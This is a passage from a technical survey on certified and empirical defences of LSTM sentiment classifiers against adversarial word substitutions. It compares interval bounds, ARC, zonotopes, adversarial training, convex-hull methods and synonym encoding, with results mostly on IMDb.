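- A linear layer computes $z = a \cdot x + b$ with fixed weights $a$. If the inputs lie between $\ell$ and $u$, then $z$ lies within $|a| \cdot \frac{u-\ell}{2}$ of the value at the centre of the box, $a \cdot \frac{\ell+u}{2} + b$.
- Sigmoid and tanh always rise with their input, so applying them to the two ends of a range gives the two ends of the new range.
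- For a product $pq$, the extremes always occur at the ends of both ranges. The rule computes the four products $\ell_p\ell_q$, $\ell_p u_q$, $u_p\ell_q$ and $u_p u_q$, and takes the smallest and the largest.

The last step of the calculation gives a lower limit $\ell_s$ on the score $s$ for the correct label. The usual training loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, falls as the score rises, so no variant of the review can have a loss above $\log(1+e^{-\ell_s})$. If $\ell_s$ is positive, the classifier labels every variant correctly, and the review counts towards certified accuracy. Otherwise, the calculation does not determine whether any variant is mislabelled.

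### One step through the memory cell

One entry of the cell state follows the update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$. Suppose the rules have already produced a forget gate in $[0.6, 0.8]$, an old cell in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, an input gate in $[0.4, 0.7]$ and a candidate in $[-0.2, 0.6]$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t c_{t-1} &: \{-0.30,\ 0.30,\ -0.40,\ 0.40\} &&\Rightarrow [-0.40,\ 0.40]\\
i_t g_t &: \{-0.08,\ 0.24,\ -0.14,\ 0.42\} &&\Rightarrow [-0.14,\ 0.42]\\
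c_t &: &&\phantom{\Rightarrow}\ [-0.54,\ 0.82]
\end{aligned}
$$

The update widens the cell's range from 1.00 to 1.36. If the next word gives the same ranges for the gates and the candidate, the width grows to about 1.65.

In this example, each update keeps 80% of the old width, because the forget gate can be as high as 0.8, and adds 0.56, the width of the second product. If the gate ranges stayed the same, the total width would level off at $0.56/(1-0.8) = 2.8$, or at 11.2 if the forget gate could reach 0.95. In a real LSTM, the gates depend on the hidden state, so their ranges widen as its range widens. Once the forget gate's upper limit is close to 1, each update can keep nearly all of the old width, and the cell's range can grow with every word of a long review. The final tanh still keeps the hidden state between −1 and 1, but a range nearly that wide gives almost no information about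 the label.

Part of this width comes from combinations of values that can't occur. Suppose there are only two permitted words, and the gates depend only on the word. The original word gives a forget gate of 0.8, an input gate of 0.4 and a candidate of 0.6, and the substitute gives 0.6, 0.7 and −0.2. These values produce exactly the ranges above. The new cell is then either $0.8c_{t-1} + 0.24$ or $0.6c_{t-1} - 0.14$, so it lies within $[-0.44, 0.64]$, which has a width of 1.08 instead of 1.36. The interval rules also allow a forget gate of 0.8, an input gate of 0.7 and a candidate of 0.6 together, which neither word produces. This excess can arise at every position, and later updates carry it forward.

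The problem also occurs outside reviews. *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of networks that read text in images, notes that LSTM certifiers unfold the recurrence into a much deeper network, so the loss of precision compounds as the text gets longer.

### Training for tight bounds

For a normally trained LSTM the limits are useless. Jia and colleagues therefore included them in the training objective. For each review they minimised

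$$(1-\kappa)\cdot \text{loss} \;+\; \kappa\cdot \text{upper limit on the loss},$$

with $\kappa$ rising to 0.8 for the film reviews. Take a review with a score of 1.3 and a lower limit of −0.2. Its ordinary loss is 0.24 and the upper limit on its loss is 0.80, so the objective is 0.69. Most of that comes from the limit, and training will mainly adjust the weights to raise the lowest score that any variant could receive. Ordinary backpropagation can do this because the interval rules are themselves simple calculations with derivatives.

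Training begins with boxes of no size and enlarges them gradually. A factor $\epsilon$ draws each side of the box towards the original word's vector:

$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j + \epsilon\,(u_{ij} - \phi(x_i)_j).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the box contains only the original vector, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it has its full size. For the LSTM, $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ rose over the first 20 passes through the training data.

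Jia and colleagues say that growing the box slowly is important, but their LSTM results are less clear. Using a full-size box from the start while the weight $\kappa$ still grew from zero lowered certified accuracy on development reviews from 62.5% to 43.7%. When $\kappa$ also had its final value from the start, certified accuracy was 62.0%, almost as good as with the full schedule. Perhaps the network trains almost normally while $\kappa$ is small and develops such loose bounds that later training struggles to tighten them. For the convolutional network, growing the box helped even with $\kappa$ constant, raising certified accuracy from 65.3% to 74.5%.

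The cell example suggests two ways an LSTM can tighten its bounds. It can respond less to the differences between words in a substitution set, which lowers the 0.56 that each update adds to the width. It can also forget faster. If the forget gate's upper limit were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the width would level off at 1.4 instead of 2.8. But faster forgetting also limits what the network can carry from one part of a review to another.

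An LSTM trained with interval bounds can still learn to use its memory. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word. The trained LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. However, the sequences were only three to ten words long, and the network first needed 50 passes of ordinary training, so the result is weak evidence about reviews of several hundred words.

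### The learned layer over GloVe

Boxes around GloVe vectors give loose bounds. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.7)$, and the network's output depends only on the second coordinate minus the first. That difference is 0.1 for both words, but the smallest box containing both vectors also contains $(0.6, 0.3)$ and $(0.2, 0.7)$, so the interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 0.5.

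The solution was to insert a small learned layer between the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and the LSTM. It applies a linear transformation to each word's vector and sets negative results to zero. The box then goes around the transformed vectors. In the example, a layer that computes the difference gives both words the value 0.1, so the range has zero width. Drawing the box before applying the layer would give the range from −0.3 to 0.5 again.

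The convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 72.5% on the development reviews with the layer and the usual schedule. When Jia and colleagues left out the layer or drew the boxes before it, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%. Training against the bounds adapted the layer to the substitution sets. After this training, the transformed box was smaller than the original GloVe box, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

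### Results for the LSTM

Jia and colleagues ran the genetic search for 40 generations, twice as many as in the original attack. Each cell below gives accuracy under this attack, then certified accuracy, over 1,000 test reviews, including those misread from the start:

| Training | BiLSTM | Convolutional network | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9% / 0.0% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 9.6% / 0.8% |
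| Data augmentation | 33.0% / 0.0% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 34.6% / 3.5% |
| Interval bounds | 64.7% / 63.0% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 68.9% |

The 75% figure often used to summarize this paper, including in its abstract, is the convolutional network's result. The LSTM scored about ten points lower, below even the network that averages word vectors and ignores their order.

For data augmentation, Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each training review. On the convolutional network, they tried up to 64 copies and still could not reach high accuracy under attack. Random copies rarely contain the combinations of changes that an attacker would look for, whereas the interval bound covers all of them.

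The LSTM's result is probably lower because it had to give up more accuracy during training to keep its bounds tight over a long chain of updates. Loose bounds alone can't explain the difference, since the LSTM also withstood the attack less often than the other networks. Its certified accuracy is only 1.7 points below its accuracy under attack, so at most a few more reviews are robust but not certified.

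The loss of clean accuracy supports this explanation. The convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues give no such figure for the LSTM, but *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) reports that a BiLSTM trained by this method labelled 76.8% of unaltered IMDb reviews correctly. Undefended GloVe BiLSTMs usually reach about 89%, so on these numbers the guarantee lowers an LSTM's clean accuracy by about twelve points.

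The networks weren't overfitting. The convolutional network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the accuracy.

Against the convolutional network with interval training, the attack usually either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed altogether. It rarely succeeded by accumulating many small shifts. The reviews on which it still succeeded were mostly ones where the network had low confidence from the start. The network had more than 70% confidence in the correct label for only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

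Each pass of interval training took two to four times as long as a normal one. Checking a trained network is much faster than attacking it. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds with the convolutional network, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Counting the edits

The boxes used by Jia and colleagues allow for an attacker who changes every word, which is more than most attacks need. They also keep each word at a fixed position, so they can't represent deleting or duplicating a word. Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems with a method called ARC (abstract recursive certification).

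ARC keeps a separate range of LSTM states for each number of edits made so far. Let $H_{j,k}$ contain every state the network can be in after the first $j$ words if the attacker has replaced exactly $k$ of them. Word $j$ is either the original, in which case the attacker had already made all $k$ replacements, or a substitute, in which case there were $k-1$ before it:

$$H_{j,k} = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_j,\, H_{j-1,k}) \;\sqcup\; \mathrm{LSTM}(\text{box of } S_j,\, H_{j-1,k-1}).$$

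The sign $\sqcup$ means the smallest range that contains both ranges. To allow deletions, one adds $H_{j-1,k-1}$ unchanged, because the network never reads the deleted word. For a duplication, the network reads $x_j$ twice.

A 200-word review with three substitutes for each word has 179,701 variants with at most two replacements. Running them all would take about 36 million LSTM updates, while ARC needs about 1,000 updates with intervals. However, joining ranges loses precision. If one group of variants leads to $[1,2]$ and another to $[10,12]$, the joined range is $[1,12]$, most of which neither group can reach.

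On IMDb, Zhang and colleagues trained BiLSTMs against at most one or two replacements. With so few edits it is feasible to try every variant, so they could also measure the exact robust accuracy:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified, one replacement | Exact, one replacement | Certified, two replacements | Exact, two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, any number of replacements | 76.8% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
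| Convex hull, any number of replacements | 82.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC, trained for one | 87.7% | 77.8% | 82.6% | – | – |
| ARC, trained for two | 86.3% | – | – | 71.0% | 78.2% |

A smaller threat reduces clean accuracy much less, and with ARC it stayed at 86–88%. A certified accuracy of zero does not necessarily mean that a network lacks robustness. The network trained with the convex-hull defence from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* was correct on every variant of about four reviews in five, the best result for two replacements, but the interval method could not prove this for any of them.

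The interval-trained network's exact accuracy fell to 68.3% with two replacements. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, an attacker who could replace every word reduced an interval-trained network's accuracy to 64.7%. Although the two networks were trained separately, the figures fit the observation that attacks on an interval-trained network succeed with a couple of changes or not at all. There are no comparable results for ARC's networks against larger attacks. A proof for two replacements does not cover TextFooler, which changes about 11 words in an average review.

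Zhang and colleagues tested deletions and duplications only on single-sentence film reviews, not on IMDb. In one example, a normally trained network labelled "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material" as positive. When an attacker could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two, a normally trained LSTM had an exact robust accuracy of 55.1%, and ARC could certify 0.5% of the sentences. Training with ARC raised exact robust accuracy to 64.0% and the certified share to 55.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 80.2%. With up to five edits of each kind, ARC certified 41.7% of the sentences, some of which had about $10^{10}$ variants.

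### Bounds that remember where a value came from

Intervals are loose because they discard the connections between values. Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, used zonotopes instead, which are shapes that record some of these connections. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$, each between −1 and 1. The two synonyms from the GloVe example lie on the line

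$$x_1 = 0.4 + 0.2\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 + 0.2\,\varepsilon_1 ,$$

and the difference $x_2 - x_1$ is exactly 0.1, because the unknown cancels out. Linear layers therefore lose no precision.

Products need an approximation. For the input gate and candidate of the cell example, the simpler version of the method gives

$$i_t g_t = 0.2\,i_t + 0.55\,g_t - 0.11 + 0.06\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}} .$$

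Taken alone, this allows values from −0.20 to 0.42, a slightly wider range than the four-product rule gives. But all of the variation except the part with the new unknown remains tied to $i_t$ and $g_t$, so most of it can cancel against other terms that depend on the same word. A finer version approximates the sigmoid, the tanh and their product in a single step, which adds less error.

Cert-RNN mainly certifies robustness to small shifts in a word's vector, rather than to word substitutions. It looks for the largest $\epsilon$ such that every coordinate of one word's vector can shift by up to $\epsilon$ without changing the label. The LSTM experiments on film reviews used 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and, instead of IMDb, the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, in which texts average about 22 words. The average certified shift was 0.0080. Synonyms almost certainly differ by far more than that in most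 GloVe coordinates, so a region of this size is unlikely to contain any other word. The result measures how sensitive the network is to each word but doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker with a list of synonyms. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, deals with attacks that change several inputs at once.

The greater precision also takes a lot of computing time. Du and colleagues report a running time of about 41 hours for this LSTM, which had only 32 hidden units. *POPQORN* (2019), an earlier certifier for recurrent networks, took more than 24 hours for a single word in the same kind of test.

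For networks trained with interval bounds, tighter methods may not be worth the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN on 100 single-sentence reviews with up to three replacements. On a normally trained network, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%. On a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC 67%, and ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence compared with 12.7 minutes for POPQORN. The comparison is unfair to POPQORN, which crashed on 45% of the sentences in the second test and had to cover a larger region than the substitution sets. Still, ARC's increase from 5% to 67% shows that training can make a network much easier to certify with simple bounds.

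### Word vectors trained for smaller boxes

The learned layer of Jia and colleagues changes the boxes only indirectly, through the loss at the end of the network. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the word vectors themselves to make the boxes small. For each word $w$ with substitution set $S(w)$ they minimise

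$$\sum_j \max_{w' \in S(w)} \bigl|\phi(w)_j - \phi(w')_j\bigr| \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\bigl(d(w, v_m),\, \alpha\bigr) + \alpha .$$

The first sum measures how far the box extends from the word, added up over all coordinates. On its own, this term would pull the whole vocabulary together, because chains of neighbours connect even words with opposite meanings. The rest of the formula prevents this by pushing $w$ away from $M$ randomly chosen words $v_m$ until each is at least a distance $\alpha$ away, where $d$ is the sum of the differences over all coordinates.

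With these vectors and interval training, certified accuracy on IMDb rose from 76.73% to 84.78%. With the new vectors and a single pass of ordinary training, certified accuracy was 72.37%, and more ordinary training lowered it. These results are for a convolutional network, so they don't show how much an LSTM would gain. Smaller boxes should help any network that starts from them, but an LSTM would still widen the ranges at every update.

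The 84.78% also isn't directly comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues list 67.83% for that earlier convolutional network, so the test conditions evidently differed. It is safer to compare the 84.78% with the 76.73% for their own interval-trained network.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate covers only the substitution sets used to compute it. Jia and colleagues trained their LSTM against the full lists of neighbours, but its certified accuracy of 63.0% applies to the lists left after the language-model filter, which can remove more than half of the candidates. An attacker who ignores the filter, or who takes synonyms from WordNet or HowNet, can use words that the proof does not cover. Wang and colleagues report that their networks also resist unfamiliar substitutions well, but they observed this under attack and did not prove it. The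 same limit applies to the statistical guarantees that Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) obtained in *SAFER* by random smoothing.

An attacker can also remove "terrible" from the network's input by misspelling it, because words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary are deleted. A reader would hardly notice the misspelling, and the certificate doesn't cover deletions. ARC could in principle cover them, up to a fixed number per review.

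Certificates are also hard to use on incoming reviews, because the proofs start from the original text and the owner of a classifier may receive only the altered one. A certificate computed around the altered text may not cover the original, since the neighbour lists aren't symmetric. For example, a word may have "horrific" among its eight nearest neighbours without being among the eight nearest to "horrific". Without the correct label, the owner also can't tell a robust correct answer from a robust mistake. Certified accuracy on test reviews therefore estimates how often the classifier will remain correct under attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted label of any particular incoming review is correct.

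## Training on synonyms: adversarial training, convex hulls and merged words

Interval training makes an LSTM provably robust on many reviews, but it lowers clean accuracy by about twelve points. Other defences provide no proof of robustness but preserve more accuracy. Some train the network on harmful alterations found by a fast search, and others change the word vectors so that synonyms have nearly or exactly the same vector.

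The genetic attack was too slow to generate new alterations at every training step. Gradients can be computed fast enough, but following one usually leads to a point in the embedding space that doesn't correspond to any word.

### Small shifts in the word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained an LSTM on such points without looking for a matching word. Let $s$ be all the word vectors of a review joined into one long vector, and $p(y \mid s)$ the probability of the correct label. The perturbation is

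$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s).$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises the correct label's probability fastest, so $r$ points the opposite way, to lower it fastest. $\epsilon$ sets the length of the perturbation for the whole review. The network trains on both $s$ and $s + r$, with the same label. It could make this training pointless by learning word vectors so large that a shift of length $\epsilon$ would hardly matter. Miyato and colleagues therefore rescale the vectors so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training text.

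A variant, virtual adversarial training, finds the shift that most changes the network's own prediction and penalises that change. It needs no labels, so it can also use the dataset's 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The network was first trained as a language model on IMDb reviews, and its 256-dimensional word vectors were not GloVe vectors.

| Training | Test reviews misclassified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
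| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |

Random noise helps less because it seldom points in a harmful direction. An average review of 239 words gives $s$ about 61,000 coordinates. In that many dimensions, a random vector of length $\epsilon$ typically extends only about $\epsilon/\sqrt{61{,}000}$, or $\epsilon/247$, along the gradient, while the adversarial perturbation extends the full $\epsilon$. Training on the adversarial perturbation makes the network less sensitive to small changes in each training review, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the quirks of individual reviews.

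Adversarial training also improved the word vectors. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", a weakness that GloVe shares. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth, and the cosine distance between the two words had grown from 0.361 to 0.463. The nearest neighbours of "great" had moved closer to it.

Miyato and colleagues did not intend the method as a defence, despite its name. They point out that a perturbed vector doesn't correspond to any word, and that an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer. The perturbations are also too small to imitate word swaps. In their experiments, a perturbation with a length of $\epsilon = 5$ across the entire review worked very well. After the rescaling, a typical word vector has a length of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$, so swapping "great" for its nearest neighbour, at a cosine distance of 0.159, would move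 the input by about 9.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Luu and colleagues nevertheless tried this kind of training as a defence. They let each word's vector move anywhere within a ball and tested radii from 0.1 to 1. With the best version, a GloVe BiLSTM had 20.1% accuracy under the genetic attack and 11.7% under PWWS, compared with 1.0% and 0.2% without the defence. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.5% to 84.6%, perhaps because they chose the radius for robustness alone.

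### Using one gradient to choose real synonyms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, used the gradient only to choose among real synonyms. Their substitution set for a word contains every word within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted GloVe space. If $J$ is the training loss and $v$ gives a word's vector, replacing $w_i$ with $\hat w$ raises the loss by about

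$$\bigl(v(\hat w) - v(w_i)\bigr)\cdot \nabla_{w_i} J .$$

The attack computes this estimate for every permitted swap, makes the swap with the highest value, and repeats until the label changes or it has replaced a quarter of the words. Each round needs only one backward pass, whereas a search without gradients would have to run the classifier on every candidate.

Papernot and colleagues had also used derivatives to choose words, but they considered only the signs of the coordinates. Suppose the gradient at a word is $(0.5, -0.2)$, and replacing the word with one of its two synonyms would move the vector by $(0.4, 0.1)$ or $(0.1, -0.3)$. The estimated effects are $0.20 - 0.02 = 0.18$ and $0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11$, so the projection method chooses the first synonym. The sign rule would choose the second because both coordinates change in a harmful direction, although the total effect is smaller.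 In tests on AG's News, a collection of short news articles in four categories, the sign rule reduced an LSTM to 61.5% accuracy when Wang and colleagues restricted it to synonyms, while the projection method reduced the same network to 31.0%.

The attack is fast enough to make full adversarial training practical. It took 29 seconds to attack 200 news texts on the LSTM, while PWWS took 28,203 seconds. At the faster rate, altering 25,000 training texts would take about an hour. Film reviews are longer and would take more time, but still far less than with the genetic attack.

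The defence, known as ATFL, generates an altered text $\tilde x$ for each training text $x$ with the network's current weights and minimises

$$\alpha J(x) + (1-\alpha) J(\tilde x) + \lambda\,\|F(x) - F(\tilde x)\|,$$

where $F$ gives the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities. The last term, called logit pairing, penalises any difference between the scores for the two texts. Both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.5. The next table separates the effects of the terms on the LSTM. Accuracy under attack refers to 200 news texts and an improved genetic attack that can change the same word more than once.

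| Training | Clean accuracy, full test set | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 26.5% |
| Logit pairing, without the loss on altered texts | 91.9% | 24.0% |
| Loss on altered texts, without logit pairing | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Both (ATFL) | 92.0% | 88.0% |

Most of the protection evidently comes from training on the altered texts with their labels. Logit pairing adds five percentage points, or ten texts in a sample of 200. A BiLSTM with ATFL had an accuracy of 92.1% on clean texts and 87.5% under the same attack.

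Wang and colleagues tested ATFL on news, encyclopaedia entries and questions from an online forum, but not on film reviews. News articles are shorter, which makes them easier to defend. The closest evidence for IMDb comes from Dong and colleagues, who adapted a method by Ebrahimi and colleagues that chooses substitutions with the same kind of gradient estimate. After training on these substitutions, their BiLSTM had an accuracy of 83.2% on clean text, 72.5% under the genetic attack and 66.7% under PWWS. This is a large improvement over training with balls. Both methods perturb the network's input along its gradient, so most of the improvement apparently comes from following the gradient to real synonyms.

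### Training inside the convex hull

Even a good gradient estimate can miss harmful swaps, because it is accurate only for small changes to a word's vector. An alternative is to let each word's vector move continuously within the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors, which is the smallest convex region that contains them.

In a two-dimensional example, the original word is at $(0,0)$ and two synonyms are at $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, each a distance of 5 away. The convex hull of these points is a narrow triangle with an area of 3.5. The smallest upright box that contains them has an area of 16. It includes the corners $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, which are far from all three words and where unrelated words may lie. A circle centered on the original word that reaches both synonyms has an area of about 79, most of it in directions where there are no synonyms. Any smaller circle would exclude both synonyms.

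The difference between the convex hull and the box is even greater with 300-dimensional vectors. A word and its eight synonyms are nine points, so their hull has at most eight dimensions, while the box around them usually has all 300. Interval training has to keep the network's label the same across the entire box, which helps explain why it lowers clean accuracy.

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the permitted words:

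$$\hat v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1 ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the $j$th word in the substitution set for position $i$. An attacker inside the hull therefore only has to adjust the weights. If the network's score depended linearly on each vector, the most harmful choice would always be a corner of the hull, which is a real word. In an LSTM it can also be a mixture of words, which no attacker could write.

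Zhou, Zheng and colleagues developed a defence based on these mixtures, called Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. For each word in a training review, it works as follows:

1. It collects the word's neighbours, using the same kind of list as the genetic attack, and the neighbours of those neighbours.
2. It draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. With the setting for IMDb, most of the weight usually falls on one word, so the mixture resembles a real substitution. The more distant neighbours get on average a tenth of the weight of the direct ones.
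3. It takes three gradient steps that change the weights to make the correct label less probable.
4. It trains the network on every point along the way.

The published formula for the gradient step seems to contain an error. It subtracts the same number, the gradient's length, from the logarithm of every weight. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would cancel this change, so the formula should presumably use the gradient's direction as well.

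Training on mixtures updates the vectors of all the words in a mixture, so synonyms move together. To classify a review, DNE draws 16 random mixtures from the hulls of the review's words and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. Training must include the neighbours of neighbours because, if an attacker has replaced "terrible" with "horrific", DNE draws mixtures from the hull around "horrific", which may contain words that are not neighbours of "terrible".

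A separate test on IMDb removed these parts one at a time. Under a genetic attack that did not use the language-model filter, the full method had 75.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the more distant neighbours, to 40.8% without the gradient steps, and to 62.6% when training updated only the vector of the original word. With one random mixture instead of 16, it was 66.0%. Averaging predictions therefore adds less than ten points, and most of the protection comes from training.

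The method of Dong and colleagues, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), also searches the hull but steers the search towards real words. For this it uses the entropy of the weights,

$$H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij},$$

which is 0 when one word has all the weight and 2.20 when nine words share it equally. With 90% of the weight on one word and 10% on another, it is 0.33. The network's weights $\theta$ and the mixture weights $w$ then pull the following objective in opposite directions:

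$$\min_\theta \max_w \; -\log p(y \mid x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat x)\bigr) - \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(w_i).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the review with mixtures in place of its words, and KL measures how much the two predictions differ. The search looks for mixtures that change the prediction a lot without spreading the weight over many words. Training then brings the prediction for those mixtures closer to the prediction for the original review. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\beta$ to 4, and ran the search for ten gradient steps.

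On a convolutional network, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. Without the entropy term, the model apparently learns to resist mixtures that no attacker can use. Logit pairing alone did poorly in the ATFL experiments, but ASCC works well even though it too has no separate loss for altered inputs and relies on making two predictions agree. Pairing may therefore have failed in those experiments because its weight was too small, or because the attack used in training found different perturbations.

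### What the hull defences achieve on IMDb

Each figure below covers 1,000 test reviews. Reviews that the network misclassified before the attack count as failures. The genetic attack includes the language-model filter. Dong and colleagues used a BiLSTM and Zhou and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM, both with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors.

| Defence | Tested by | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
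|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dong and colleagues | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Interval bounds | Dong and colleagues | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| ASCC | Dong and colleagues | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| None | Zhou and colleagues | 89.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Random synonyms, averaged predictions | Zhou and colleagues | 89.7% | 40.5% | 37.7% |
| Adversarial training without hulls | Zhou and colleagues | 85.6% | 56.6% | 35.4% |
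| Interval bounds | Zhou and colleagues | 76.8% | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| DNE | Zhou and colleagues | 88.2% | 80.5% | 82.3% |

Both hull defences beat interval training in every column. DNE loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy and ASCC loses 6.0. The loss can be larger on other networks. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

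DNE's lead over ASCC under PWWS doesn't show that it is more robust, because the two papers probably used versions of PWWS that were not equally strong. For interval training, both papers report the same clean accuracy and the same result under the genetic attack, but their PWWS figures differ by 12.6 points. Under the genetic attack, DNE and ASCC are 1.5 points apart, or 0.5 points without the language-model filter. Bouri and Saoud later compared several defences on one BiLSTM, which avoids most of these differences between papers.

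Randomness alone doesn't explain DNE's results, although random predictions could confuse an attacker who relies on small changes in confidence. A defence that replaces words with random synonyms and averages the predictions also has random output, but the genetic attack without the language-model filter reduced its accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 77.2% for DNE.

Training ASCC's BiLSTM took about two hours on one graphics card. Each update requires roughly eleven times the computation of an ordinary one, because the search takes ten gradient steps before the network's weights change. DNE's search takes three steps, but Zhou and colleagues give no training time.

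None of these results proves robustness. Hull training uses only the points that a gradient search finds, whereas interval bounds cover every point in a box. A hull also loses its simple shape after passing through an LSTM's gates, which makes exact bounds difficult. The exhaustive check by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni is better evidence of a hull-trained network's robustness, but it covers at most two replacements.

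### Giving synonyms the same vector

Much of ASCC's protection comes from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from a network trained with ASCC, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. The new LSTM had 84.1% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 88.5% and 7.9% with frozen GloVe vectors. An LSTM can therefore be fairly robust with ordinary training if synonyms already have similar vectors.

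The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) goes further and gives synonyms identical vectors. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) put an encoder before the network to replace each word with a code, which is a word that represents its group of synonyms. They build the groups from the counter-fitted GloVe space, where a word's synonyms are its ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. If a word has no code yet, it takes the code of its closest synonym that has one. If none of its synonyms has a code, the word becomes its own code. In both cases, any of the word's synonyms that still lack a code then get the same one.

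This procedure breaks some of the chains that connect words with opposite meanings, and word frequency determines which chains break and where. Suppose five words form a chain in which each is a synonym only of the words next to it: "bad", "poor", "weak", "soft", "gentle". "Bad" is the most frequent, so it becomes the code for itself and "poor". If "soft" is next in frequency, neither of its synonyms has a code yet, so it becomes a new code for itself, "weak" and "gentle", and the chain breaks between "poor" and "weak". If "weak" is next instead, it gets the same code as "poor", and that code then spreads to "soft" and, through "soft", to "gentle". All five words then share one code, and the network can't tell "gentle" from "bad".

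With two groups, the network can distinguish praise from criticism better, but an attacker can change its input by replacing "poor" with "weak". SEM's training is otherwise ordinary, so nothing in it makes the network resist that change. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) makes the related criticism that training with one fixed code per word is too restrictive when an encoded test text is far from the training texts. It proposes random substitutions during training instead.

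SEM's advantage is that it takes little computation. The encoder depends only on the vocabulary and the vectors, so the defender builds it once and can use it with any network. Wang and colleagues tested it on IMDb with LSTMs, BiLSTMs and other networks, attacking 200 reviews that each network had classified correctly. They report almost the same accuracy on unaltered texts as without the encoder. In the later ATFL experiments on AG's News, an LSTM with SEM had 90.9% accuracy on unaltered texts and kept at least 85.5% under five attacks. ATFL did slightly better, with 92.0% and at least 88.0%, but had to generate altered texts throughout training.

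Merging all words connected by chains of substitutions, as Jia and colleagues tried, guarantees robustness to those substitutions. Dong and colleagues report that such a classifier has a clean and robust accuracy of 71.3% on IMDb. ASCC is more accurate, both on clean reviews and under attack, but gives no such guarantee. SEM is somewhere in between, because its smaller groups preserve more meaning but a substitution can still move a word from one group to another. If ten words in a review had such substitutions, with two possible codes each, a defender could check all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different inputs. A long review with fifty such words would have about $10^{15}$, too many to check one by one.

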